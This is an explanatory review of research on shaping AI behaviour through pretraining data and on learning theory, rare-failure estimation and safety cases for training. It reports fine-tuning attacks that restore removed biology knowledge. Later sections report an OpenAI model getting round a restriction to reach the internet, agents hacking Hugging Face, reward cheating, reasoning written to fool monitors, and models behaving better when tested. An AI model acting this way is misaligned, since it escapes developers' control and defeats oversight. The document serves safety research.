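A likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning only has to make it usable again, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the attacker's data. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so filtering is an obstacle only if good data are hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

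Filtering offers no protection when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and put the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models and the control both answered well. A model that can search the web could find such abstracts itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

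O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had another model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last stage of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the tests.

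Filtering may also work less well on tendencies than on facts. In 2025, two other groups removed toxic or other harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety fine-tuning their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

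### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

A filter has to find nearly all the dangerous documents, and it usually removes harmless ones too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98 per cent of its targets, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are targets. Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who work on vaccines.

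Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training on all the data but controlling which weights learn from which examples. The developer reserves some neurons for one subject, such as virology. Training on a virology example then goes as follows:

1. The network processes the example in the usual way, using all its neurons, and the program calculates the loss.
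2. The program works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each weight.
3. On the way back, it multiplies the signal through each neuron by a mask, which is 1 for the reserved neurons and 0 for the others in the same layers.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights using these masked slopes.

Other examples update the network normally. After training, the developer deletes the reserved neurons and the knowledge should go with them.

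The mask must change what the network learns without changing what it outputs. If a is a neuron's output and m its mask, the program replaces a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the program calculates slopes. The expression always equals a, so the output is the same for every m. Its slope is m, so a mask of 0 blocks learning through that neuron.

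For example, suppose a network's output is the sum of a shared weight of 0.2 and a reserved weight of 0, and the correct output is 1. With squared error, the slope for both weights is −1.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would raise both by 0.16. With the mask, the shared weight stays at 0.2 and the reserved weight eventually rises to 0.8. Deleting the reserved weight then returns the output to 0.2.

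This example also shows why routing might work when the developer has labelled only some of the virology. Suppose the reserved weight has reached 0.7 when an unlabelled virology example arrives. The error is now 0.1 instead of 0.8, so the shared weight gets an eighth of the push it would have had at the start. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Absorption requires the reserved neurons to be active on unlabelled examples, so that they can reduce the error there.

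### How well routing works

Cloud and colleagues first tested removing knowledge from a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees, the subject of a fifth of the stories. They trained at least five models per condition and varied how many of the forest stories were labeled. With incomplete labels, routing removed more than filtering did, even after they fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. Filtering resisted fine-tuning best when the labels were complete. Routing also made the models worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

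They then routed 20 virology-related tokens (words and word fragments) to reserved neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage became selective only after 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and a short attempt to reteach virology from two examples. The loss was then 0.182 higher than before deletion on virology text and 0.032 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

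Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. In another experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid was meant to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. Its trainers could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that avoided the ghost when observed but often went to it when unobserved. Cloud and colleagues used the labelled episodes to train separate diamond and ghost modules, then steered the agent with the diamond module. With labels for 5 per cent of episodes, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many labels. A language model's good and bad conduct may be harder to divide into two modules that each work alone.

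Shilov and colleagues refined the method so that text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved weights, text labelled as safe trains the network with those weights switched off, and uncertain text updates all the weights. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned four models on biology until each matched an ordinary model: this one, two trained on filtered text, and one corrected after training with RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge.

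| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million |

The last figure may overstate the masked model's advantage, because that model was also somewhat worse at everything else. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with less-trained filtered models that were equally good at general text, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared late in the fine-tuning. Masking was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training computation.

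They also measured how much knowledge ends up in the shared weights. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many. Separately, they found that Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights even when no masks were applied, as absorption predicts.

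In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. A company could train one model and switch on the virology module only for approved users. The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of subjects, whereas filtering the training data would require a separate model for each combination.

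They score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A score of 0.6 on a removed subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. Even without knowledge of the subject, a model scores above zero, because general knowledge of English helps with any text. When only half the data had labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally.

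A simpler method also worked for removing a single, fully labelled subject. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. Keeping the subject out of the shared weights was enough for this kind of removal, but the add-ons, unlike the modules, interfered with one another when several were active.

### Pretraining on text about AI that behaves well

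A pretrained model predicts text, so when a prompt presents it as an AI assistant, its answer depends on how its training data portray AI. Much of the writing about AI in that data describes machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such stories make a model behave worse and whether examples of AI behaving well make it behave well.

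The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The control was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model with a different final stage of pretraining. They removed most text about AI from the second model's training data. The other two models were trained on the control's data plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed an AI facing a difficult choice, and it behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

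The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in the remaining questions, which came from textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
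|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two models with added stories make a good comparison, because they were trained on the same amount of artificial text about similar situations and differed mainly in what the AI did. The fall to 6 per cent on the other questions suggests that the model didn't just memorise the right choices. But a model that guesses would choose badly half the time, so the control's 45 per cent is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining makes models misbehave. Also, the test measures which action a model selects from a list, and a model might act differently during a long task.

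Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the control. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the control, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that bad examples make bad models. The researchers suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. This resembles the explanation for why removing toxic text can backfire.

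The error bars in the study come from varying the wording of the prompt, not from repeating the training, so they don't show how much the result depends on the random seed. The fine-tuning data also mostly covered misuse and toxic language, while the test measured deception and power-seeking. Fine-tuning on the behaviours in the test might have closed much of the gap.

### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

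The data that developers need for fine-tuning can also teach the model a bad habit. For example, answers from a help forum might be accurate but flattering. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting are meant to let the model learn what is useful in the data without picking up the habit.

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user", and leave it out when people use the model. This could work because, in Ren and Sutherland's formula, training pushes an answer less the more probable it already is. If a flattering answer has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the push is one eighth as strong. Whatever the model still learns about flattery affects its answers to ordinary prompts only to the extent that the network processes those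 prompts like the ones with the instruction. The instruction doesn't make the accurate content more probable, so the model still has to learn that content.

In preventative steering, researchers look for a direction in the network's internal values that accompanies the trait, for instance by comparing the average values for flattering and plain answers. They add a push in that direction during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose matching the forum answers takes a value of 2 along the flattery direction and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced the 2. If the researchers add the 2 themselves, the weights don't need to change in that respect, and the value returns to 0 when the push is removed.

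Both methods require developers to know which trait to expect. They are also meant to stop fine-tuning from adding a trait, so they offer little against one that pretraining has already produced. With inoculation prompting, the trait might come back if a user's request resembles the training instruction. A fair test of inoculation prompting also needs a comparison model fine-tuned on the same answers with an unrelated instruction, because any extra text makes the training prompts less like ordinary ones and could weaken everything the model learns, including the trait.

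### Early changes compared with later corrections

The best evidence for acting early comes from experiments on removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, Shilov and colleagues with RMU, and Roland and colleagues with a method that makes a model's predictions on the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible. Fine-tuning undid all three corrections far more easily than it undid filtering. The experiments used different data and models with 254 million to 6.9 billion weights, so the result probably doesn't depend on one unusual set-up.

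The groups are not fully independent, though. Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers on routing, and Kyle O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*. Stella Biderman is an author of both *Deep Ignorance* and the position paper that cites it as an example of the more robust methods a science of training could offer.

The evidence on good conduct comes mainly from one study, by Tice and colleagues, and it doesn't show that examples of good conduct have to be added early. They report that adding the examples only in the last 10 per cent of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The kind of training may matter more than its timing, since in pretraining the model learns to predict the examples as ordinary text rather than imitate them as answers.

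Theory contributed little to these methods. The masks in gradient routing follow directly from the update rule, but Cloud and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on which text they routed, which neurons they reserved and how strong they made the masks. They proposed absorption to explain results they already had. Nobody predicted that false biology papers would raise a filtered model's scores, or that stories about bad AI would make a model behave better after fine-tuning. Patterning is the main attempt to calculate the training data from a theory, and it has so far been tested on smaller or narrower problems.

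### Cost and scale

Filtering and adding documents take little compute compared with training, but testing their effects takes a lot. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors. A developer can try a new output filter on a finished model in an afternoon, while a change to pretraining data may require training a new model. Adding good examples only near the end of pretraining would make experiments require much less compute, because developers could start from an existing model.

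The measured losses in capability are mostly small. Tice and colleagues report a drop of at most 4 percentage points in average score on seven common benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues found no general decline, but acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss. Some loss is unavoidable when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, as in virology, because no choice of weights or documents can separate them completely.

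Roland and colleagues provide the best evidence on scale. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the data in proportion. Larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects but kept up on everything else, and the modular models showed nearly the same pattern. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific information.

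Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same amount of text about the removed subject, about half a million tokens. At 20 training tokens per weight, that is 0.05 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.0005 per cent of the largest's. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 600 times as many tokens. The researchers also did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and the modular model with 5 billion weights gave an odd result on virology, which they attribute to its settings.

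Mislabelled data may become a bigger problem for filtering as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite work showing that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models get larger, so a filter that misses the same fraction of a larger dataset lets through more than enough of these documents to influence the model. In their own tests of routing, the share of knowledge that leaked into the shared weights fell as models grew, but those models had only 8 million to 64 million weights.

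Most of these experiments also stop before the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. A company would have to repeat the tests on the finished assistant.

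## Whether theory could assure behaviour before deployment

Tice and colleagues used 4,174 questions to test whether their models chose well. Even if a model had chosen well on all of them, it might still choose badly in one case out of 1,400. A test of this size is enough to compare two ways of training, but far too small to show that a model is safe to release to millions of people. Supporters of a theory of learning argue that understanding training could make up for what tests cannot show.

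### What a clean test result proves

Let p be the true rate at which a model fails, and suppose that n independent tests turn up no failure. The chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. If the tests turn up one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

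| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours corresponds to the last row. Even a failure rate of one in a million is high for a popular service, because a service that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that large-scale use can make improbable events eventually certain.

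Someone also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, three million answers would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A second model could judge them instead, but if it missed half of the failures, the developer would need six million tests for the same bound. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have to check thousands of false alarms. The developer also can't save effort by rewording 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, because those tests would not be independent. In the worst case, they would provide no more evidence than 1,000 tests.

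The bound also covers only requests like those in the test, and people's requests change after a release. Suppose one request in 10 million has an odd form that makes the model fail half of the time. Three million tests would probably include no such request. If a user then publishes the form and one request in 1,000 uses it, the model will fail about once in every 2,000 requests, even though the developer ran the test correctly. And if a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, more tests of the same kind won't help, because none of them will show how it behaves in ordinary use.

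### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, want to calculate such rates from the network's internal workings instead of waiting for failures. According to Newmoney.gr, a Greek business site relaying a New York Times report, the researchers assume that every response of a model has a mathematical explanation, however unpredictable it looks. They hope that finding these explanations will let them predict dangerous behaviour before it happens.

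The centre's paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the problem exactly. Inputs x follow a known distribution D, the model M turns each input into an output, and a formal test C returns 1 if the output has the unwanted property. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

when this probability is much smaller than 1/n and the developer can afford only about n samples. Counting failures would then nearly always give zero, whether the true probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper studies a simple case in which the model always outputs its most probable token, and the unwanted property is that it outputs one particular token.

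We can learn more from a model's internal numbers than from its outputs. Suppose that, over the chosen inputs, the unwanted token's logit is on average 5 below the highest logit among the other tokens, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 1. A thousand inputs are enough to estimate both figures, even though the model is unlikely to output the token on any of them. If the gap is normally distributed, the model will output the token about 3 times in 10 million. But if the standard deviation is really 1.1, the probability is almost ten times higher, and the true distribution may have a different shape that far from its average. The calculation replaces millions of tests with an assumption about rare cases, and that assumption has to be justified.

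*Estimating Rare Events* breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It scores inputs by how close they come to producing the unwanted output, then multiplies the probabilities of getting from each score level to the next. For example, if a tenth of inputs reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on through six levels, the final probability is one in a million. If the estimates at the six levels are independent, 1,000 samples at each level give about the same precision as 18 million direct samples. The method works only when near-failures lead towards failures. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password, the score may not rise until the prompt contains the whole password.

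Neither approach could yet assure that a network's answers will be truthful and harmless, because nobody can write down the distribution of everything that people will ask, or a formal test for harm. The estimates also apply to finished weights, so a developer could use them to learn how often a network fails but not how training made it fail. Mike Winer, a mathematician at ARC, told the New York Times that his team has about a 1 per cent chance of playing a decisive part in preventing humans from losing control of AI. He thinks that is enough to justify the work.

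### A reason for behaviour to carry over

Wang and Murfet's bracket networks show what an explanation could add to a test. The nesting rule and the counting rule both fitted the training data, but someone who knew which rule a network had learned could predict its answers to strings missing from that data. If a theory showed that a certain dataset, architecture and optimiser lead to the nesting rule, a developer would have reason to be confident about untested inputs, to the extent that the network followed the rule.

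For a large model, the equivalent would be a reason to expect that good behaviour in training and evaluations will continue in situations developers can't stage, such as long real-world tasks. Resolution, the organisation behind *Patterning in Practice*, exists to find such reasons. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They write that most of the AI companies' methods are reactive and give little insight into whether or when those methods will fail.

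Some of the reasons Resolution hopes to find would come from a better scientific understanding of deep learning. If researchers knew enough about how data and optimisation shape a network, they could rule out some outcomes before training began. The founders don't expect a complete theory, but they think a partial one could improve current methods, for instance by changing how companies train a model after pretraining.

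Other reasons would be asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely once quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Resolution notes that such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can, rather than to produce a proof for neural networks.

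A guarantee of this kind can be true without giving a figure for a particular run. Suppose a proof shows that the failure rate after n training examples is at most C/√n, where C is a constant. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in a million then takes a trillion examples if C is 1, and 10,000 trillion if C is 100. Without a value for C, a developer doesn't know whether a planned run is long enough. Knowing C doesn't help either if the real network breaks the proof's assumptions. Resolution's founders accept that their proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, and that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof gives.

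Resolution has the money to try many approaches at once. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. The grant will pay for small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, so Resolution will depend on AI companies to try its methods on the largest models.

### Averages and rare cases

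Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, after mechanics, the branch of physics that relates forces to motion. They want it to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and describe the training process, internal features and final weights in one account. They also want it to be useful, including by giving AI safety work rigorous foundations.

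Proponents of such a theory prefer accurate predictions of the average case to strict bounds on the worst case. This seems the wrong preference for safety, but the guarantees that classical learning theory proved for simple learners can't explain how well neural networks perform. A developer who used those guarantees as forecasts would expect far worse results than networks actually give.

A theory that predicts averages could also, in principle, predict how often rare failures happen, because a failure rate is the average score when every failure scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. But the theory would have to be extremely precise. In the most accurate of Videau and colleagues' forecasts, the average error was 0.39 per cent of the loss, or about 0.008 at a loss of 2. Loss and failure rate are different quantities, but an error of 0.008 in a predicted failure rate would be too large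 to distinguish one failure in a million from one in 200.

A failure rate for ordinary requests is also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers search for the worst requests. A proof that covered every input would cover attacks too, but in its 2024 sketches of safety arguments, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and described the ideal conclusion as a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A useful bound for attacks might limit the probability of finding a failure with a given amount of searching, but no current theory of training provides one.

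Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory. They probably mean unusual networks and tasks, not unusual prompts. A developer who relied on the theory for safety would still need to know which cases it doesn't cover. If a theory predicted the mechanism a network learns, researchers could study how that mechanism fails and use methods like ARC's to estimate how often.

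### Curvature and meaning

Current theories describe training with quantities such as curvature, eigenvalues and learning coefficients, whereas developers describe the behaviour they want in terms of meaning, such as being honest or refusing to help with a weapon. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They give the example of writing a formula that separates dogs from cats using the brightness of each pixel, and observe that people invented deep learning because such formulas are so hard to write.

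They propose dividing the work. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks, to biology. They compare the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. An interpretability researcher might find the circuit a model uses when it deceives someone, and a theorist might then work out which training conditions produce that circuit. The theorist could also check common assumptions in interpretability, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, or that a circuit occupies only a few parts of the network.

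This works only if the interpretability researcher identifies the right circuit, and Biderman and colleagues collect evidence that it is easy to pick the wrong one. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal values into features that people can label, have produced plausible features even for models whose weights were still random. Two autoencoders with different random starts can also find different features in the same model. In the language model BERT, single neurons appeared to represent simple concepts, partly because researchers had examined them on narrow datasets.

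Biderman and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on unfamiliar inputs, chosen so that the supposed mechanism still works but the obvious shortcuts do not. Such tests matter because some networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another scored well on standard data by relying on simple patterns in the wording, then failed when researchers wrote sentences in which those patterns gave the wrong answer. If a developer mistook such a shortcut for real understanding, a perfect theory of how the shortcut forms would only make the developer more confident in the mistake.

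### Deciding what the network should do

Developers can't use a theory of training to decide which behaviour is right. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI used the makeup of the world's population as its target, while an example from Biderman and colleagues uses American employment figures for each profession. These targets would produce different pictures of a CEO.

Resolution says singular learning theory might show developers when and how to intervene in training, but it can't show them what behaviour to aim for. The organisation looks to scalable oversight for that, which covers methods for supervising models whose work people can't easily check. In debate, for example, two models argue opposing sides of a question in front of a judge, whose verdict becomes the reward.

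In theory, the best strategy in such a debate might be to argue honestly, but gradient descent might never reach that strategy and could settle on arguments that merely persuade the judge. The founders write that debate would be useless if practical training could not reach its safe outcomes. They want learning theorists to work out which outcomes training can reach, and oversight specialists to work out which of those are worth reaching. This division of labour is sensible, but so far it is only a plan. The patterning experiments did not test it, because the researchers had chosen the target in advance.

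### Whether engineering is enough

Many people in AI think developers don't need a deeper theory as long as large experiments, benchmarks and repairs keep improving models. Deployment supports this view. A service that answers 100 million requests a day handles three million in about 45 minutes. A developer could release a model to a small group, watch for failures, fix them and widen access step by step, collecting more evidence from real use than any laboratory test provides.

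Biderman and colleagues accept that these methods work, but argue that developers using them improve one system at a time without learning why it improved. Developers can't foresee the next failure, repairs don't reliably carry over to other systems, and success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar contrast between technology people trust because they understand it and technology they trust because it has worked. He points out that the same theory of gravity applies at the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit, whereas most predictions about deep learning hold only in settings close to the ones that produced them.

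A gradual release with good monitoring may be all a developer needs to deal with rude or inaccurate answers, because people can tolerate a few failures while the developer learns from them. But a gradual release is a poor way to learn about failures that should never happen even once, such as an agent escaping its developer's control. A clean record for one model also proves little about the model that replaces it.

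People who prioritise immediate safeguards object that companies can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues want to add to such safeguards, not replace them, but the two methods they suggest adding, *Deep Ignorance* and *Gradient Routing*, came mostly from experiment.

### Complexity, time and automation

Some researchers doubt that any useful theory is possible, because networks are too complicated and their training is partly random. Biderman and colleagues answer that partial and approximate theories can still guide expectations, as scaling laws do, and that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics all deal successfully with random processes. Simon and colleagues add that very different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Behaviour that many systems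 share should have a simpler explanation than the details of any one of them. But how alike networks are is still unsettled, because the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

The comparison with thermodynamics supports a theory of loss better than a theory of safety. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule because the differences between molecules cancel out. But if a model helps one person build a weapon, a million harmless answers don't cancel out that harm.

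Others point out that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers from physics and neuroscience have since joined the search, and that major sciences usually take at least several decades to develop. This is a fair defence of the project, but the timescale is worrying for anyone who needs results soon. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect the theory to solve in the next decade, including what determines the exponents of scaling laws and why some optimisers beat others. None of the ten is to predict whether a model will deceive its users, and the closest is to find a mathematical definition of a feature.

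Resolution's founders think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, left OpenAI in 2021 believing there was enough time to develop safeguards. He now puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control within three years at 50 per cent if development continues as it is. These are personal estimates, and other researchers expect much slower progress. If the estimates are even roughly right, a theory that takes ten years will come too late for the systems that most worry its supporters.

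Simon and colleagues answer that parts of a theory can be useful before the whole exists. They cite scaling laws and rules for setting learning rates, which help developers train efficiently, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel, which trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The kernel methods can help developers find the source of a fault after it appears, but none of these tools yet assures a model's behaviour before deployment.

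AI systems might also shorten the wait by doing the research themselves. Biderman and colleagues warn that if automated research produces better models without explanations people can follow, developers will get results faster but won't understand any better how those results could fail. Simon and colleagues expect the main advances to come from people working with AI. They also argue that unless people are willing to let AI oversee itself, they need a theory they can understand.

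Resolution is counting on automation and thinks theory suits it best, because a proof is easier to check than a promising experimental result. A false idea would have to pass both mathematical and experimental tests. The founders admit that current models lack the judgement to choose good definitions and worthwhile experiments, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time. Winer already has AI models explore several mathematical problems at once. But another researcher told the New York Times that some AI-written proofs use such unfamiliar reasoning that even specialists struggle with them. If people can't follow a proof, they can't tell whether its assumptions fit the network they want to trust.

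### Safety cases for training

Developers have to decide whether to train and release models long before a complete theory exists. Companies in other dangerous industries make such decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can combine tests, physical barriers, procedures and theory, as long as it shows how they support the conclusion.

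On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases for the training process itself. In July, its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also halted training of its most capable models after one of them got round a restriction and reached the internet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

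Some of the guidelines already rest on predictions about how models learn. OpenAI advises developers to clean their training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and to keep the models' written reasoning hidden from automated graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model could learn to write it while continuing to cheat, and people who monitor the reasoning would lose their best warning. Other guidelines cover containment and monitoring, including records that nobody can alter and alarms that automatically pause a run.

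In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list covers the dangers its writers thought of, and a more capable model may find others. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

OpenAI resumed training before it had complete safety cases. It restarted reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, two days after it published the guidelines, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had added safeguards by then, but outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research later reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the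 processes the company had introduced. It also explained that OpenAI relies heavily on isolating models during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Layers of protection offer a way around the testing problem if they fail independently. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 100, isolation fails against one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one attempt in 100. If these events are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in only one run in a million. A developer can check each of the three rates with a few hundred tests, instead of running three million to check the combined rate directly. But if the attempts sophisticated enough to get past the isolation also evade the monitoring, the combined rate is one in 10,000. Testing each layer separately can't establish whether the layers fail independently.

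Outside assessors are now examining some of the claims that such an argument needs. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. He thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers.

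Apollo will examine four claims. Three are about finished models or people's ability to monitor them: strong tests don't bring out subversion, models haven't attempted it in internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it. The other is that training did not encourage subversion. For that claim, Apollo will look for evidence in training data, checkpoints and records of changes OpenAI made during training. It may well find rewards for cheating, but it has no formula for predicting how many such rewards it takes to make a model cheat elsewhere, or whether a model that received none could still learn to cheat elsewhere.
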